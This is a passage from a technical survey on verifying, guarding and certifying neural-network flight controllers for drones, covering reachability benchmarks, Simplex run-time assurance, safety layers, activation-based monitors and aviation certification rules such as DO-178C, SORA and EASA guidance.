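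The proof required simplifying the formula for the glider's angle to the airflow, splitting the range of starting heights into pieces and using time steps of 0.01 seconds. Some runs still took more than eight hours. When several starting variables were allowed to vary, the computed sets grew until the program crashed. The proof therefore covers only a single line of starting states in a six-dimensional space, using simplified equations and assuming still air. The aerodynamics were harder to handle than the network, which had only 11 hidden neurons.

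### FABRIC and the competition benchmarks

Developers compare reachability tools on shared problems from ARCH-COMP, an annual verification competition. Its neural-network category includes a quadcopter problem called QUAD, on which Kessler and colleagues based their reachability test. Each problem comes with fixed equations and usually a fixed controller, so a pass doesn't apply to another drone. Kessler and colleagues describe the equations as linear or fairly simple, but no tool could verify the spacecraft-docking problem in the 2024 results they cite.

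*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) uses three other ARCH problems to test whether combining forward and backward analysis makes verification easier. FABRIC computes sets of states forward from the starting states for most of the time horizon, and backward from the goal or the forbidden states for the last few steps. To prove that the system avoids forbidden states, FABRIC must show that the forward set does not overlap a backward set containing every state that might lead to one. To prove that the system reaches its goal, it must show that the forward set fits inside a backward set containing only states that are certain to get there.

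The researchers trained three policies for each problem, with half, the same and twice as many neurons as in the competition's controller. These are the verification times in seconds:

| Problem and policy | Neurons per hidden layer | Forward only | FABRIC, reaching the goal | FABRIC, avoiding forbidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart, small | 50 | 2 | 11 | 6 |
| Cart, medium | 100 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
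| Cart, large | 200 | 3 | 17 | 9 |
| Car, small | 250 | 1,303 | 281 | 292 |
| Car, medium | 500 | 1,158 | 261 | 260 |
| Car, large | 1,000 | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
| Aircraft attitude, small | 32 | 6,980 | 8,365 | 4,001 |
| Aircraft attitude, medium | 64 | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 |
| Aircraft attitude, large | 128 | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

One forward run checks both properties, so its time should be compared with the sum of the last two columns. By that measure, FABRIC was two to four times faster for the car and slower for the other two problems.

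The small policies took longer to verify than the medium ones for both the car and the aircraft. Doubling the medium policy's neurons made forward analysis 2.5 times slower for the car but only 24% slower for the aircraft. The policies came from separate training runs, so they probably differed in behaviour as well as size. An engineer who shrinks a network to speed up its proof can time the verification before and after to check whether the change helped.

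The aircraft problem is the closest of the three to drone flight, but it covers only the vehicle's orientation and rotation, without disturbances, for ten steps of 0.1 seconds each. Forward analysis took more than an hour and a half to verify that one second of motion.

The published definitions are also worth checking. The car's definition limits its operating domain to speeds between −1 and 1 but starts the car at 1.5. This is probably a misprint, but a real error of this kind could leave dangerous states out of the proof, because backward analysis searches only within the domain.

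### Controllers that use a camera

A controller that steers from images is harder to verify because no equation gives the image a camera will record from a given state. Engineers model the camera with a learned renderer, a network that produces an image from the state, and then verify the renderer, controller and vehicle together.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) builds renderers with extra inputs for physical conditions such as lighting, so a proof over a range of these inputs covers a stated range of conditions. Earlier work used generative adversarial networks, whose extra inputs are random numbers with no physical meaning. The new renderers reproduced held-out images more accurately than these networks, with as little as 1/130 of the parameters.

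The main test was a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle, starting up to 60 metres away at up to 30 m/s. The researchers divided these starts into 10,000 cells. For each cell, they first simulated random starts to look for crashes, then tried forward and backward analysis:

| Images and renderer | Verified | Crash found | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, earlier renderer and earlier method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
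| Greyscale, earlier renderer and new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, new renderer and new method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Backward analysis verified 3,774 greyscale cells, more than any other technique. Nearly all of the unresolved colour cells had not yet been analysed.

Most of the crashes would happen with any controller. At full braking, the benchmark's car decelerates at 7.93 m/s² and needs almost 57 metres to stop from 30 m/s. At that rate, no controller could stop in time from about 32% of the starts, while simulation found crashes in 35% of the cells. An operating region for a drone should likewise leave out starts that no controller could survive, such as a fast dive just above the ground, because including them makes the failure count a poor measure of the network's performance.

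The guarantees apply only to the rendered images. Akinwande and colleagues trained their renderers on frames from a driving simulator, and no formal result links those frames to a real camera. The colour results use a simpler image network than the original benchmark, and its average distance error is 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17 metres for the original. The proof is simplified by allowing the lighting to change completely from one frame to the next, which makes it stricter than necessary.

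The braking problem has only two state variables. A quadcopter has 12, so a grid with the same 100 divisions per variable would need 10²⁴ cells. Keeping a conventional attitude controller can simplify the task for a drone that steers by camera, but a proof for the whole flight would still have to cover the camera-based steering and the attitude controller together.

### What interpretation adds to a proof

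Studying the network helps an engineer decide what to prove. The barrier function shows that the altitude controller keeps the drone within 1.25 metres of its target, but it does not show that the drone may hover half a metre too high. The plot of activation patterns does show this, so an engineer who has seen it can add the requirement that the drone settle within 10 centimetres of the target. A verifier will then immediately return a counterexample, such as hovering at z = 0.3.

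The engineer can also use the patterns to explain that counterexample and find the bias that causes it. Without them, engineers usually add the failure to the training set and hope that retraining fixes it.

Interpretation can also shorten the proof. Cutting the state space along the lines 2z + 3v = 0 and 2z + 3v = 1 gives three regions, and the controller is linear in each. A tool that cuts along the height and speed axes needs many small boxes to follow these slanted lines. The barrier proof also started from an interpretation of the network, as a linear controller plus a correction between 0 and 1. For larger networks, an engineer can look in the first-layer weights for useful directions to cut along.

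Verification can also correct an interpretation. If someone has labelled the second neuron "too high", a verifier can check whether the neuron is ever active while the drone is below its target height. It will find that the neuron is active during some fast climbs below the target, which disproves the label.

However, a label or a tree cannot replace the proof. A neuron's label usually comes from recorded flights, but the proof has to cover states that no one recorded. A proof about a tree fitted to the network covers only the tree unless the engineer has also bounded the difference between their commands. The engineer also has to measure wind strength and how quickly the motors respond, because interpreting the network can't show either.

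## Guarding the network in flight

A network that has passed every check still needs a guard in flight, because the drone may leave its operating region or stop matching the model. For example, the barrier proof shows that the altitude controller keeps the drone within 1.25 metres of its target as long as the wind accelerates it by at most 1.5 m/s². If the drone drops a payload that made up a third of its weight, and the autopilot still calculates thrust for the old weight, the drone no longer matches the model used in the proof. It can then hover only if the network commands about −3.3 m/s². With the drone at rest, the network gives that command 2.1 metres above the target, which is beyond the 2-metre limit.

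*Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) attributes many failures to gaps of this kind rather than to programming errors. A run-time monitor can check the assumptions and the limits on altitude, speed and location during flight, and start an emergency procedure when any of them is violated.

The simplest guard is a range check on a single variable. *Understanding Bounding Functions in Safety-Critical UAV Software* (Liang, Burns and colleagues, 2021) counted 109 of these checks on safety-critical variables such as thrust, speed and sensor values in Paparazzi, an open-source autopilot. But a command to accelerate downward at 2 m/s² is harmless at 50 metres and may cause a crash at half a metre, and a fixed range on the command would either allow both or block both. Stronger guards take the drone's state into account.

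### Switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture lets the network control the drone without interference until danger is close. Engineers devised it to try out new controllers on critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which controller is in command. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the safe controller only has to keep the vehicle safe or bring it back to safety, so it can be much easier to verify than the network.

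The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Suppose the altitude controller must keep the drone from hitting a floor. The autopilot caps every command at 2 m/s² in either direction, the monitor runs ten times a second, and the safe controller commands +2 m/s² until the drone stops sinking. If the drone is sinking at 1 m/s and the network gives the worst possible command, −2 m/s², the drone will drop 0.10 metres and reach 1.2 m/s before the next check. The safe controller would then need another 0.42 metres to stop it. The monitor therefore has to switch if the drone is sinking at 1 m/s and is less than 0.52 metres above the floor.

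That distance depends on a model too. If the safe controller starts a tenth of a second late, the drone may need 0.78 metres. If the wind adds a steady downward acceleration of 0.5 m/s², it may need 0.69 metres. In both cases, a monitor set to 0.52 metres would work as designed, and the drone could still hit the floor.

The rule also causes needless takeovers. If the floor is 2 metres below the target and the drone is half a metre above the floor, sinking at 1 m/s, the network is already commanding the full +2. One remedy is to test the command the network proposes. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) do this for a simulated pendulum in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. Their monitor simulates one step of the network's command, followed by up to 100 steps of the safe controller, and intervenes only if the pendulum would leave its limits. *Synergistic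 Simplex* (2026) describes another remedy, Neural Simplex, which passes some information from the safe controller to the network to reduce the number of fallbacks needed.

In *SOTER*, Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) built Simplex guards for a surveillance drone. The unproven controller was PX4's ordinary one, which was faster but overshot corners. They generated the safe controller with a tool that guarantees its properties. A monitor checks the drone's state at fixed intervals and switches to the safe controller if any sequence of commands could make the drone hit an obstacle within two intervals. It switches back once the drone is well clear of the obstacles. A course took 10 seconds with the PX4 controller alone, 14 with the guard and 24 with only the safe controller.

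The monitor also guards the battery. It subtracts the most charge the drone could use over the next two intervals from the present charge, and lands the drone if the remainder is less than a landing could require. If a landing could use 15% of a full charge and the two intervals could use 2%, the drone lands when the charge falls below 17%.

In 104 hours of simulated flight, the unproven controllers were in command more than 96% of the time, and the safe ones took over and averted a likely failure 109 times. The drone also crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In each crash, the monitor had switched to the safe controller, but the operating system did not run it soon enough. If the 109 takeovers don't include the crashes, the guard failed in 34 of 143 cases, or almost a quarter. Desai and colleagues believe a real-time operating system would prevent these crashes, but they had not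 yet tried one. Their setup assumed fixed, known obstacles, accurate state estimates and no wind.

Aviation engineers call the general pattern run-time assurance. According to NASA, the industry standard for it grew out of work between 2015 and 2017 on guards for small drones. The first edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), applied to unmanned aircraft. Its successor, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), covers aircraft systems in general and offers run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function at design time. An authority still decides how much credit to give run-time assurance. The scope text in AI Standards Hub's *ASTM F 3269* (2021) requires the guard's components to meet the level of design assurance that a safety assessment sets.

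The designer therefore has to keep the guard separate from the software it watches. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) warns that a badly drawn boundary between the two can force engineers to assure the complex function as rigorously as its monitor, which the monitor was meant to make unnecessary. In PX4's neural mode, for example, a monitor that took its height from the network's converted inputs would share any sign error in the conversion code, so the monitor should read the state estimate directly. Even then, a faulty estimate would affect both the network and the monitor, so a guard against hitting the ground may need its own rangefinder.

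### Correcting each command

A safety layer corrects the network's command as little as possible instead of replacing it. In the floor example, suppose the drone is 0.46 metres up, sinking at 1 m/s, and the network commands −2. A Simplex monitor would switch to +2. A safety layer would change the command to −1, the closest value to −2 that still leaves room to stop. One step later the drone is sinking at 1.1 m/s and is 0.36 metres up, which is exactly its stopping distance, so it has no margin for wind.

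Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, designed a layer that makes the drone approach its limits more gradually. A planner covers the route through a mapped maze with overlapping cells. Each cell is an ellipsoid of positions and velocities, described by a quadratic function V that is 0 at the centre and 1 at the edge. The network proposes a horizontal acceleration every tenth of a second, and the layer allows only accelerations for which

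V(next state) ≤ (1 − β) × V(present state) + β

where β is a constant between 0 and 1. If V is 0.5 and β is 0.2, V can rise to at most 0.6 in one step. The next state depends linearly on the acceleration and V is quadratic, so the allowed accelerations form an ellipse. Each cell also limits the velocity so that the path between two updates stays inside the mapped free space.

If the proposal lies outside the ellipse, the layer has to find a nearby point inside it. It starts at the centre c and repeats this step ten times:

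u ← u − γ × [(u − u_network) + 2m × g(u)^(k−1) × M(u − c)]

In this formula, u is the current candidate, M is the matrix that sets the ellipse's shape, and g(u) = (u − c)ᵀM(u − c), which is 1 on the boundary. The first term in the square brackets pulls u towards the network's proposal, and the second pulls it back towards the centre. The exponent k rises from 1 to 10, which concentrates the second pull near the boundary. Findeisen and colleagues prove that every step ends inside the ellipse if the weight m is large enough and the step size γ is small enough, so stopping early makes the answer less accurate but still keeps it inside.

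In one dimension, suppose the layer allows accelerations from −1 to 1 m/s² and the network proposes 2. The rule gives m = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, and the first step moves u from 0 to 1, the exact answer. Long, narrow ellipses take more steps. In the reported tests, using ten steps instead of one reduced the average error from about 1.4 to 0.1 m/s².

The layer was tested in simulation on a network with two hidden layers of 64 tanh neurons, which receives 32 laser range readings along with velocities and a waypoint. The network learned by imitating a model predictive controller, which uses the map to plan several seconds ahead. Each entry below covers 108 flights in six unfamiliar mazes and gives the number that reached the goal, followed by the number that hit a wall. The rest ran out of time.

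| Training examples | Trained and flown with layer | Trained with layer, flown without | Trained without layer, flown with | Trained and flown without layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 102 / 0 | 78 / 6 | 60 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| 20,000 | 90 / 0 | 54 / 0 | 102 / 0 | 90 / 0 |
| about 83,000 | 96 / 0 | 72 / 0 | 102 / 0 | 102 / 0 |

The policies trained without the layer never hit a wall in this test, so their columns give no evidence that the layer prevents collisions. But in a larger test on 72 other mazes, the policy trained without the layer on 10,000 examples hit a wall in 18 of 1,296 flights. Adding the layer prevented every collision but also reduced the number of flights that reached the goal. In one flight, the corrections brought the drone to a complete stop. Its sensor readings then stayed the same, so the network kept producing the same output and the layer kept correcting it to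 zero.

Even with the full training set, the layer corrected about two fifths of the proposals. The number of corrections shouldn't be read as a count of near misses. Most of them are weak evidence of danger, because the ellipse leaves out some safe accelerations and the typical rejected proposal lay only about 2% outside it.

The layer guarantees clearance only if the map is right, the measured state is accurate and the drone moves as the model predicts. When Findeisen and colleagues simulated a sideways gust, some flights left their cell even though every command satisfied the constraint. They have not yet flown the layer on a real drone, but an earlier version of the policy and layer compiled to about 36 kilobytes for a microcontroller. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies control barrier functions, the theory behind this layer, to the VISTA F-16, a full-size jet.

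### Choosing among certified controllers

In the most restrictive design, the network only selects which of several conventional controllers flies the drone next. An engineer has certified the whole set of controllers in advance.

Certifying each controller separately isn't enough, because switching between stable controllers can make a drone unstable. For example, one controller might pull a drone hard towards its target and another gently, both with slight damping. Either alone would eventually settle the drone. But if the network chose the gentle one whenever the drone moved away from the target and the strong one whenever it returned, the drone would gain speed on every swing.

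Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, avoid this by requiring one Lyapunov function to work for all the controllers. Let e be the 14 tracking errors: three each for position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration), plus the heading and its rate of change. If the matrix Aᵢ describes how these errors evolve under controller i, the requirement is

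AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ ≤ −Q for every i

with the same positive definite matrices P and Q throughout. The function eᵀPe then falls under every controller whenever the errors are large compared with the disturbance from the changing target path. A drone that starts inside a suitable ellipsoid therefore stays there under any sequence of choices, even a random one. Such a set is forward invariant, which gives the method its name.

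The library has 81 controllers, and a network chooses among them ten times a second. The network has about 111,000 parameters, 34 times as many as the one in PX4's neural mode, but the proof doesn't depend on any of them. A reviewer has to check the 81 controllers and the matrix P instead of the network's parameters.

The certificate covers limits on the tracking errors and nothing else, so it doesn't rule out collisions. It also assumes that the model matches the drone exactly, that the motors never reach their limits and that there is no sensing delay. Tsai and colleagues tested what happens when these assumptions fail, using a simulated 1.5 kg quadcopter that had to fly about 1.1 metres and hover. They compared their network with one fixed controller from the library and with a network that chose from a different library, which had no common P. Each entry gives the percentage of flights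 that stayed physically safe, followed by the percentage that arrived on time:

| Condition | One fixed controller | Network, certified library | Network, uncertified library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Wind of 2 m/s | 100 / 100 | 100 / 82 | 100 / 100 |
| Wrong mass, inertia and motor strength | 100 / 20 | 100 / 22.5 | 100 / 6.5 |
| Sensing delay of 60 ms | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 2 / 81.5 |
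| Model error, noise, delay and 1.5 m/s wind | 100 / 10 | 100 / 12.5 | 0 / 0 |

In 3 m/s wind, every flight stayed safe but none arrived on time. With a 100-millisecond delay, no controller kept the drone safe.

The certificate doesn't cover delay, so the difference at 60 milliseconds isn't strong support for it. The uncertified library also contained a wider range of gains, and aggressive gains tolerate delay poorly, so they may explain the failures. The fixed controller was as safe as the certified network in every test. In ideal conditions, the network's typical hover error was 10.9 millimetres, compared with 13.3 for the fixed controller. That is a small improvement for the extra complexity, although a task with more varied flying might show a larger one.

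### Checking a learned certificate in flight

If the barrier function is itself a trained network, proving that it is valid everywhere may take too long. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, check it during operation instead, only near the vehicle's present state. Their monitor works as follows:

1. Compute a set that contains every state the vehicle could reach within a chosen time, given the limits on its commands.
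2. If that set contains no unsafe state, continue.
3. If it does, find a point on the barrier's boundary between the present state and the unsafe one.
4. Check the barrier conditions for the activation pattern at that point, then for neighbouring patterns that differ by one neuron.
5. If any check fails, raise a warning and start the fallback.

The barrier is a ReLU network, so the checks within each activation pattern reduce to linear inequalities. The monitor needs a model of the vehicle but not access to the controller.

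The monitor was tested on a simulated satellite approaching another, with 323 random starts. One barrier network had 8 layers of 16 neurons, and a conventional verifier had not finished checking it after two hours. For this network, the monitor gave warnings in 5 runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and in 164 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. It gave no warnings for two smaller barriers that the verifier had proved valid.

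A warning means the barrier fails somewhere the satellite might go, not that the satellite is about to leave its safe region. Henzinger and colleagues don't report how many of the 164 runs would have become unsafe, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Checks took less than 16 milliseconds on average, well within the 100 available, but the guarantee requires every check to finish on time, which an average doesn't show. Henzinger and colleagues also note that if the vehicle is already near the edge of the certified region, the fallback may be too late.

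### Alarms based on activations

Monitoring the controller's own neurons needs no model of the drone. In the usual method, an engineer stores every activation pattern that occurred in training, and the monitor warns when a new pattern differs from all of them by more than a set number of neurons. The best-documented results come from image recognition:

- On traffic signs, the monitor in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) warned about 4.58% of images. The network had misclassified 54.54% of those, so nearly half the warnings were false.
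- On a road vehicle, the monitor in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) raised false alarms on 0.62% of inputs. A version that tolerated small input changes reduced this to 0.125%, with about the same detection rate for unfamiliar scenes such as darkness or ice. Some other monitors had no false alarms but rarely warned at all.

No one seems to have published detection or false-alarm rates for activation alarms on a drone's flight controller. The closest work, *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022), concerns the vision system that looks for a landing site.

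The false-alarm rates for road vehicles would be far too high for flight control. PX4's neural mode runs 650 times a second, so a false-alarm rate of 0.125% would produce about 49 false alarms a minute, though many would come in bursts. If a dangerous state occurred once in 10,000 checks and the alarm caught 90% of these states, only about one alarm in 15 would be real at the same false-alarm rate. Requiring several alarms in a row would remove some of the false ones, but it would also delay the fallback.

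The method is also weaker on small networks. The altitude controller has only three possible patterns, and a few ordinary flights produce all of them. It produces the same pattern when the drone is 100 metres below its target as when it is 10 centimetres below and at rest, so the alarm would not go off at 100 metres. A larger network has more patterns to tell states apart, but more of them will be missing from the training data. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) notes that existing methods give little guidance on which layer to monitor, or on inputs that look familiar but the network gets wrong.

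An alarm based on a single neuron that fires before failures needs the same measurements. On the running robot, an alarm on the neuron that supposedly predicted falls would have sounded for about 60% of an ordinary run. Until someone measures these rates on a drone, activation alarms are better used to mark parts of a flight log for inspection than to take control from the network.

### When the network leans on its guard

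If a guard corrects a network's mistakes during training, the network may never learn to avoid them. Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies, with and without guards, on three simulated tasks, and tested them with the guard on and off. In a two-dimensional spacecraft-docking task, policies trained with PPO and a Simplex guard succeeded 92% of the time with the guard on and 34% with it off. When training also penalised each intervention by the guard, the figures were 73% and 46%. In the three-dimensional docking task, the penalised policies did about equally well with the guard on (89%) and off (92%). On the third task, a pendulum, turning the guard off made no difference.

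How much a policy depended on the guard varied between training runs that differed only in their random seed, so one policy that flies safely without the guard is little evidence that the next will. Hamilton and colleagues got the most consistent results by training without a guard and penalising the policy for breaking limits. If training itself has to be safe, they recommend keeping the guard and penalising the policy when the guard intervenes.

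The maze flights show the same problem on a simulated drone. At every training budget, policies trained with the safety layer reached the goal less often when they flew without it. With 10,000 examples, they also hit walls six times, while the policies trained without the layer hit none.

Training the network with the guard can also help, because the network learns how its commands will be corrected. With 10,000 examples, the maze policies trained with the layer reached the goal in 102 guarded flights, compared with 60 for those trained without it. *FAITH* (2026) trains a learned safety filter together with the policy. Removing the filter's effect from training lowered the policy's reward and slightly reduced safety. *FAITH* suggests that the policy then proposed more unsafe actions.

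The engineer should therefore test every guarded policy in simulation both with and without the guard, and record how often the guard acts. In one pendulum experiment in *Learning When to Act* (2026), the guard overrode the network on 80.6% of steps, so the backup controller chose most of the actions. An engineer would learn little about such a system from evidence about its network.

Frequent interventions also matter because each one can fail. If the simulated surveillance drone's guard had to act 143 times in 104 hours and failed 34 times, a controller that needed the same guard twice as often would crash about twice as often.

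## Presenting the evidence for certification

An aviation authority approves an aircraft and how its operator intends to use it, so evidence about a neural network matters only if it supports that decision. For airliners, the authority traces each hazard to the software that could cause it, a process that is hard to apply to a trained network. For most small drones, the authority instead assesses the risk of the planned flights and gives little attention to the network.

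### From hazards to code

The first process starts with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list what the aircraft has to do, ask how each function could fail, and rate the worst outcome. The rating determines how rare the failure has to be. It also determines how rigorously the engineers have to develop the equipment involved, which they express as a design assurance level. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, reproduce the usual scale:

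| Severity of the failure | Permitted rate per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | below 1 in a billion | A |
| Hazardous | below 1 in 10 million | B |
| Major | below 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Minor | may be above 1 in 100,000 | D |

Level E covers failures that don't affect safety. According to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), engineers also consider how the system's architecture limits a failure when they assign a level, so an independent backup can lower the level a component needs.

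These rates apply to the failure of a function, such as losing the height measurement. Nobody can assign a meaningful failure rate to a line of code, so DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, lists objectives for how engineers write and check software, with 26 at Level D and 71 at Level A. High-level requirements state what the software has to do, and low-level requirements give enough detail to write the code. At the stricter levels, engineers have to link every requirement to the code that implements it, the tests that check it and the test results. Engineers have to be able to follow the links in both directions, because code without a requirement might do something nobody intended.

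Engineers also measure how much of the code their tests run. At Level C, the tests have to run every statement. At Level B, they also have to make every decision in the code evaluate to both true and false.

### Why a trained network breaks the chain

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) identifies two places where this process fails for neural networks. First, a programmer writes a line of code to meet a requirement, but a training algorithm adjusts all the weights together to improve a score, so nobody can trace a single weight in a large network to a requirement. Second, test coverage becomes meaningless because the program performs the same multiplications whatever the input. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which a single random input exercised all of a network's code.

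Tests that achieve such coverage can still miss the dead zone in the two-neuron altitude controller. Suppose an engineer tests the controller at rest one metre above the target and one metre below. It commands −1 and +2 m/s², both in the right direction. The two tests run every line, and each neuron is on in one test and off in the other, so they also satisfy the Level B rule. Neither test enters the dead zone. A better rule for a ReLU network would require a test in every activation pattern that can occur, including the one here with both neurons off.

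In a network this small, an engineer can still trace a violated requirement to a single parameter. For example, if the drone must settle within 10 centimetres of its target but does not, the engineer can trace the failure to the second neuron's bias of −1, one of nine parameters.

DO-178C lets engineers keep numbers such as configuration tables in a separate parameter file, provided they verify all the behaviour that results from it. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this practical for small, simple sets of parameters but impossible for large networks. Their analysis concerns deep image networks, so it's less clear whether the 212 parameters in the 8 × 8 quadcopter network from Cao and colleagues are few enough. An engineer could compare all 212 numbers with the training output in a few minutes. But every neuron in the first layer mixes 12 measurements, and every rotor command depends on all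 eight neurons in the second, so a requirement such as "descend no faster than 2 m/s" doesn't correspond to any particular part of the network. The small size still helps, because it lets verification tools check the network's behaviour over a whole range of inputs. Such a check can show that the network meets a requirement, but not which weights are responsible.

### Approval by operational risk

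Most small drones never go through this process. European authorities assess many drone flights with SORA, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, which an international group of drone regulators called JARUS developed. It covers the middle of Europe's three categories of drone operation, between low-risk flights that need no authorisation and high-risk flights whose rules resemble those for crewed aviation. The main steps are:

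1. Score the ground risk from the drone's size, its top speed and the number of people below.
2. Score the air risk from the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft.
3. Adjust both scores for any protective measures and combine them into an assurance level, called a SAIL, from I to VI.
4. Meet a list of safety objectives covering the drone, its crew and its maintenance. A higher SAIL demands stronger evidence.
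5. Show that the drone will not escape into neighbouring areas where it could do more harm.

For example, a drone one metre across that flies at less than 25 m/s over thinly populated farmland has a ground risk of 3. If it stays low in uncontrolled rural airspace, the operation is usually rated SAIL II. Version 2.5 of SORA sets a target rate for losing control of the operation at each level. The rate starts at one loss per 10 flight hours at SAIL I and tightens tenfold with each level, reaching one per million hours at SAIL VI. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, requires a type certificate for the drone at SAIL V and VI.

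Replacing a PID controller with a network changes neither risk score, but it matters in the fourth and fifth steps. If the neighbouring area is much more crowded, any software in which a single error could send the drone there has to follow a recognised development standard, which again raises the problem of tracing the weights. The designer can avoid this by adding a separate device that stops the motors independently of the network.

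### The rules in October 2026

No authority has yet adopted a complete set of binding technical rules for neural flight controllers. EASA (2026) listed the dates of its documents in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities. The other main documents are the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* and a draft industry standard from SAE International and EUROCAE.

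| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | March 2024 | guidance, not binding |
| FAA roadmap, Version I | July 2024 | sets a direction, not binding |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | draft opened for comment in August 2025 | publication planned for 2026 |
| EASA's rulemaking proposal, NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | proposed rules |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | draft, comments closed on 12 August |

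The publication date of the industry standard is uncertain. In slides from August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed for June 2026, while EUROCAE's list of projects gave 31 December 2026. Applicants should confirm the standard's status before planning development around it. The same committee's earlier report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), reviewed why existing standards don't fit machine learning and what a new one would need.

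EASA uses **learning assurance** because requirements can't be traced to code in a neural network as they can in conventional software. The applicant must show that the training data represent the conditions in which the system will operate, that engineers controlled the training process, and that the network performs well on data it has never seen. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, describes precisely defining the operating conditions as a proxy for traceability. A reviewer who can't trace a command to a requirement can at least check that it occurred within the declared conditions.

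The training method affects which guidance applies. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* reports that the rulemaking proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. A controller trained to copy a pilot could therefore fall within the proposed rules, while a network of the same size and shape trained by trial and error would not. EASA added reinforcement learning to its guidance in Proposed Issue 03, which it opened for consultation (EASA, 2026). In reinforcement learning, the simulator and reward largely take the place of the data set, so a reviewer needs to examine them just as closely.

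A second proposal, due in 2026, was to extend the framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation, but EASA's September list of recent work doesn't include it. EASA names drone manufacturers among the groups that the rulemaking will affect, so they have reason to follow it.

Explainability has been part of EASA's approach from the start. Aviation Today (2021) quoted the agency's aim of "opening the 'AI black box' as much as practicable". In its September paper, EASA says that users, organisations and authorities need enough information to understand a system's function, limits, assumptions and outputs, at a level of detail that suits the context, but it doesn't ask for a description of every neuron. The FAA's starting point is similar. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* reports that the agency sees a need for a new approach because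 aviation normally relies on designers who can explain every aspect of a system.

**Formal methods** are already accepted in aviation. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets applicants use proofs to meet some objectives that they would otherwise meet through reviews and tests. In 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published *ForMuLA*, a report on using such proofs for machine learning. Applicants still need to justify the model of the drone used in a closed-loop proof.

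Under **monitoring**, EASA asks applicants how they will detect and manage declining performance, changing data and unexpected behaviour after the system enters service. This includes checking months of flight logs for signs that the drone no longer matches the conditions in which its network was trained, so it is broader than a guard that takes over within a fraction of a second. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* also describes an EASA idea called delegated oversight, in which an independent system does the job of a human supervisor when no human is watching.

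The FAA roadmap contains fewer technical details. According to The Air Current, it is a 31-page "living document" with seven guiding principles, and it treats AI as a tool rather than a human. One principle separates learned AI, which engineers freeze before flight, from learning AI, which continues to change in use. A frozen 8 × 8 network is learned AI, which is much easier to test. Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance* reports that the FAA thinks the industry still lacks a method for assuring AI. The FAA therefore wants to work directly with applicants. Urban Air Mobility News reported that the FAA planned a policy statement asking applicants to disclose any use of AI and discuss certification early in development.

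### Two attempts to meet the existing standards

While authorities work on new rules, Dmitriev and colleagues have tried to show that some networks can satisfy the existing ones. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* addresses Level D. The researchers write the high-level requirements in ordinary language and treat the trained network as the low-level requirements, because a programmer can turn its arithmetic directly into code. Engineers then test the program against the written requirements.

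This works because DO-178C doesn't apply its objectives for low-level requirements at Level D. Engineers still can't trace individual weights to requirements, but no Level D objective requires them to. The analysis therefore shows that a network can fit into the standard at this level, but it doesn't solve the traceability problem.

Dmitriev and colleagues restrict their analysis to networks that are trained by supervised learning and stay fixed in operation. The same argument might work for a frozen network trained by evolution or reinforcement learning, but someone would have to decide how to verify the simulator. The assurance level is a more serious difficulty for drones. If a network alone keeps a crewed aircraft in the air, its failure is unlikely to be minor. A designer who wants Level D for a flight controller has to show either that a crash would do little harm or that something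 else will prevent it.

*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) next went one level higher, to Level C. It analysed a system that reads airport signs from a camera on a taxiing aircraft. At Level D, the system only informs the pilot, while at Level C it can trigger a warning or automatic braking if the aircraft passes a holding sign without permission.

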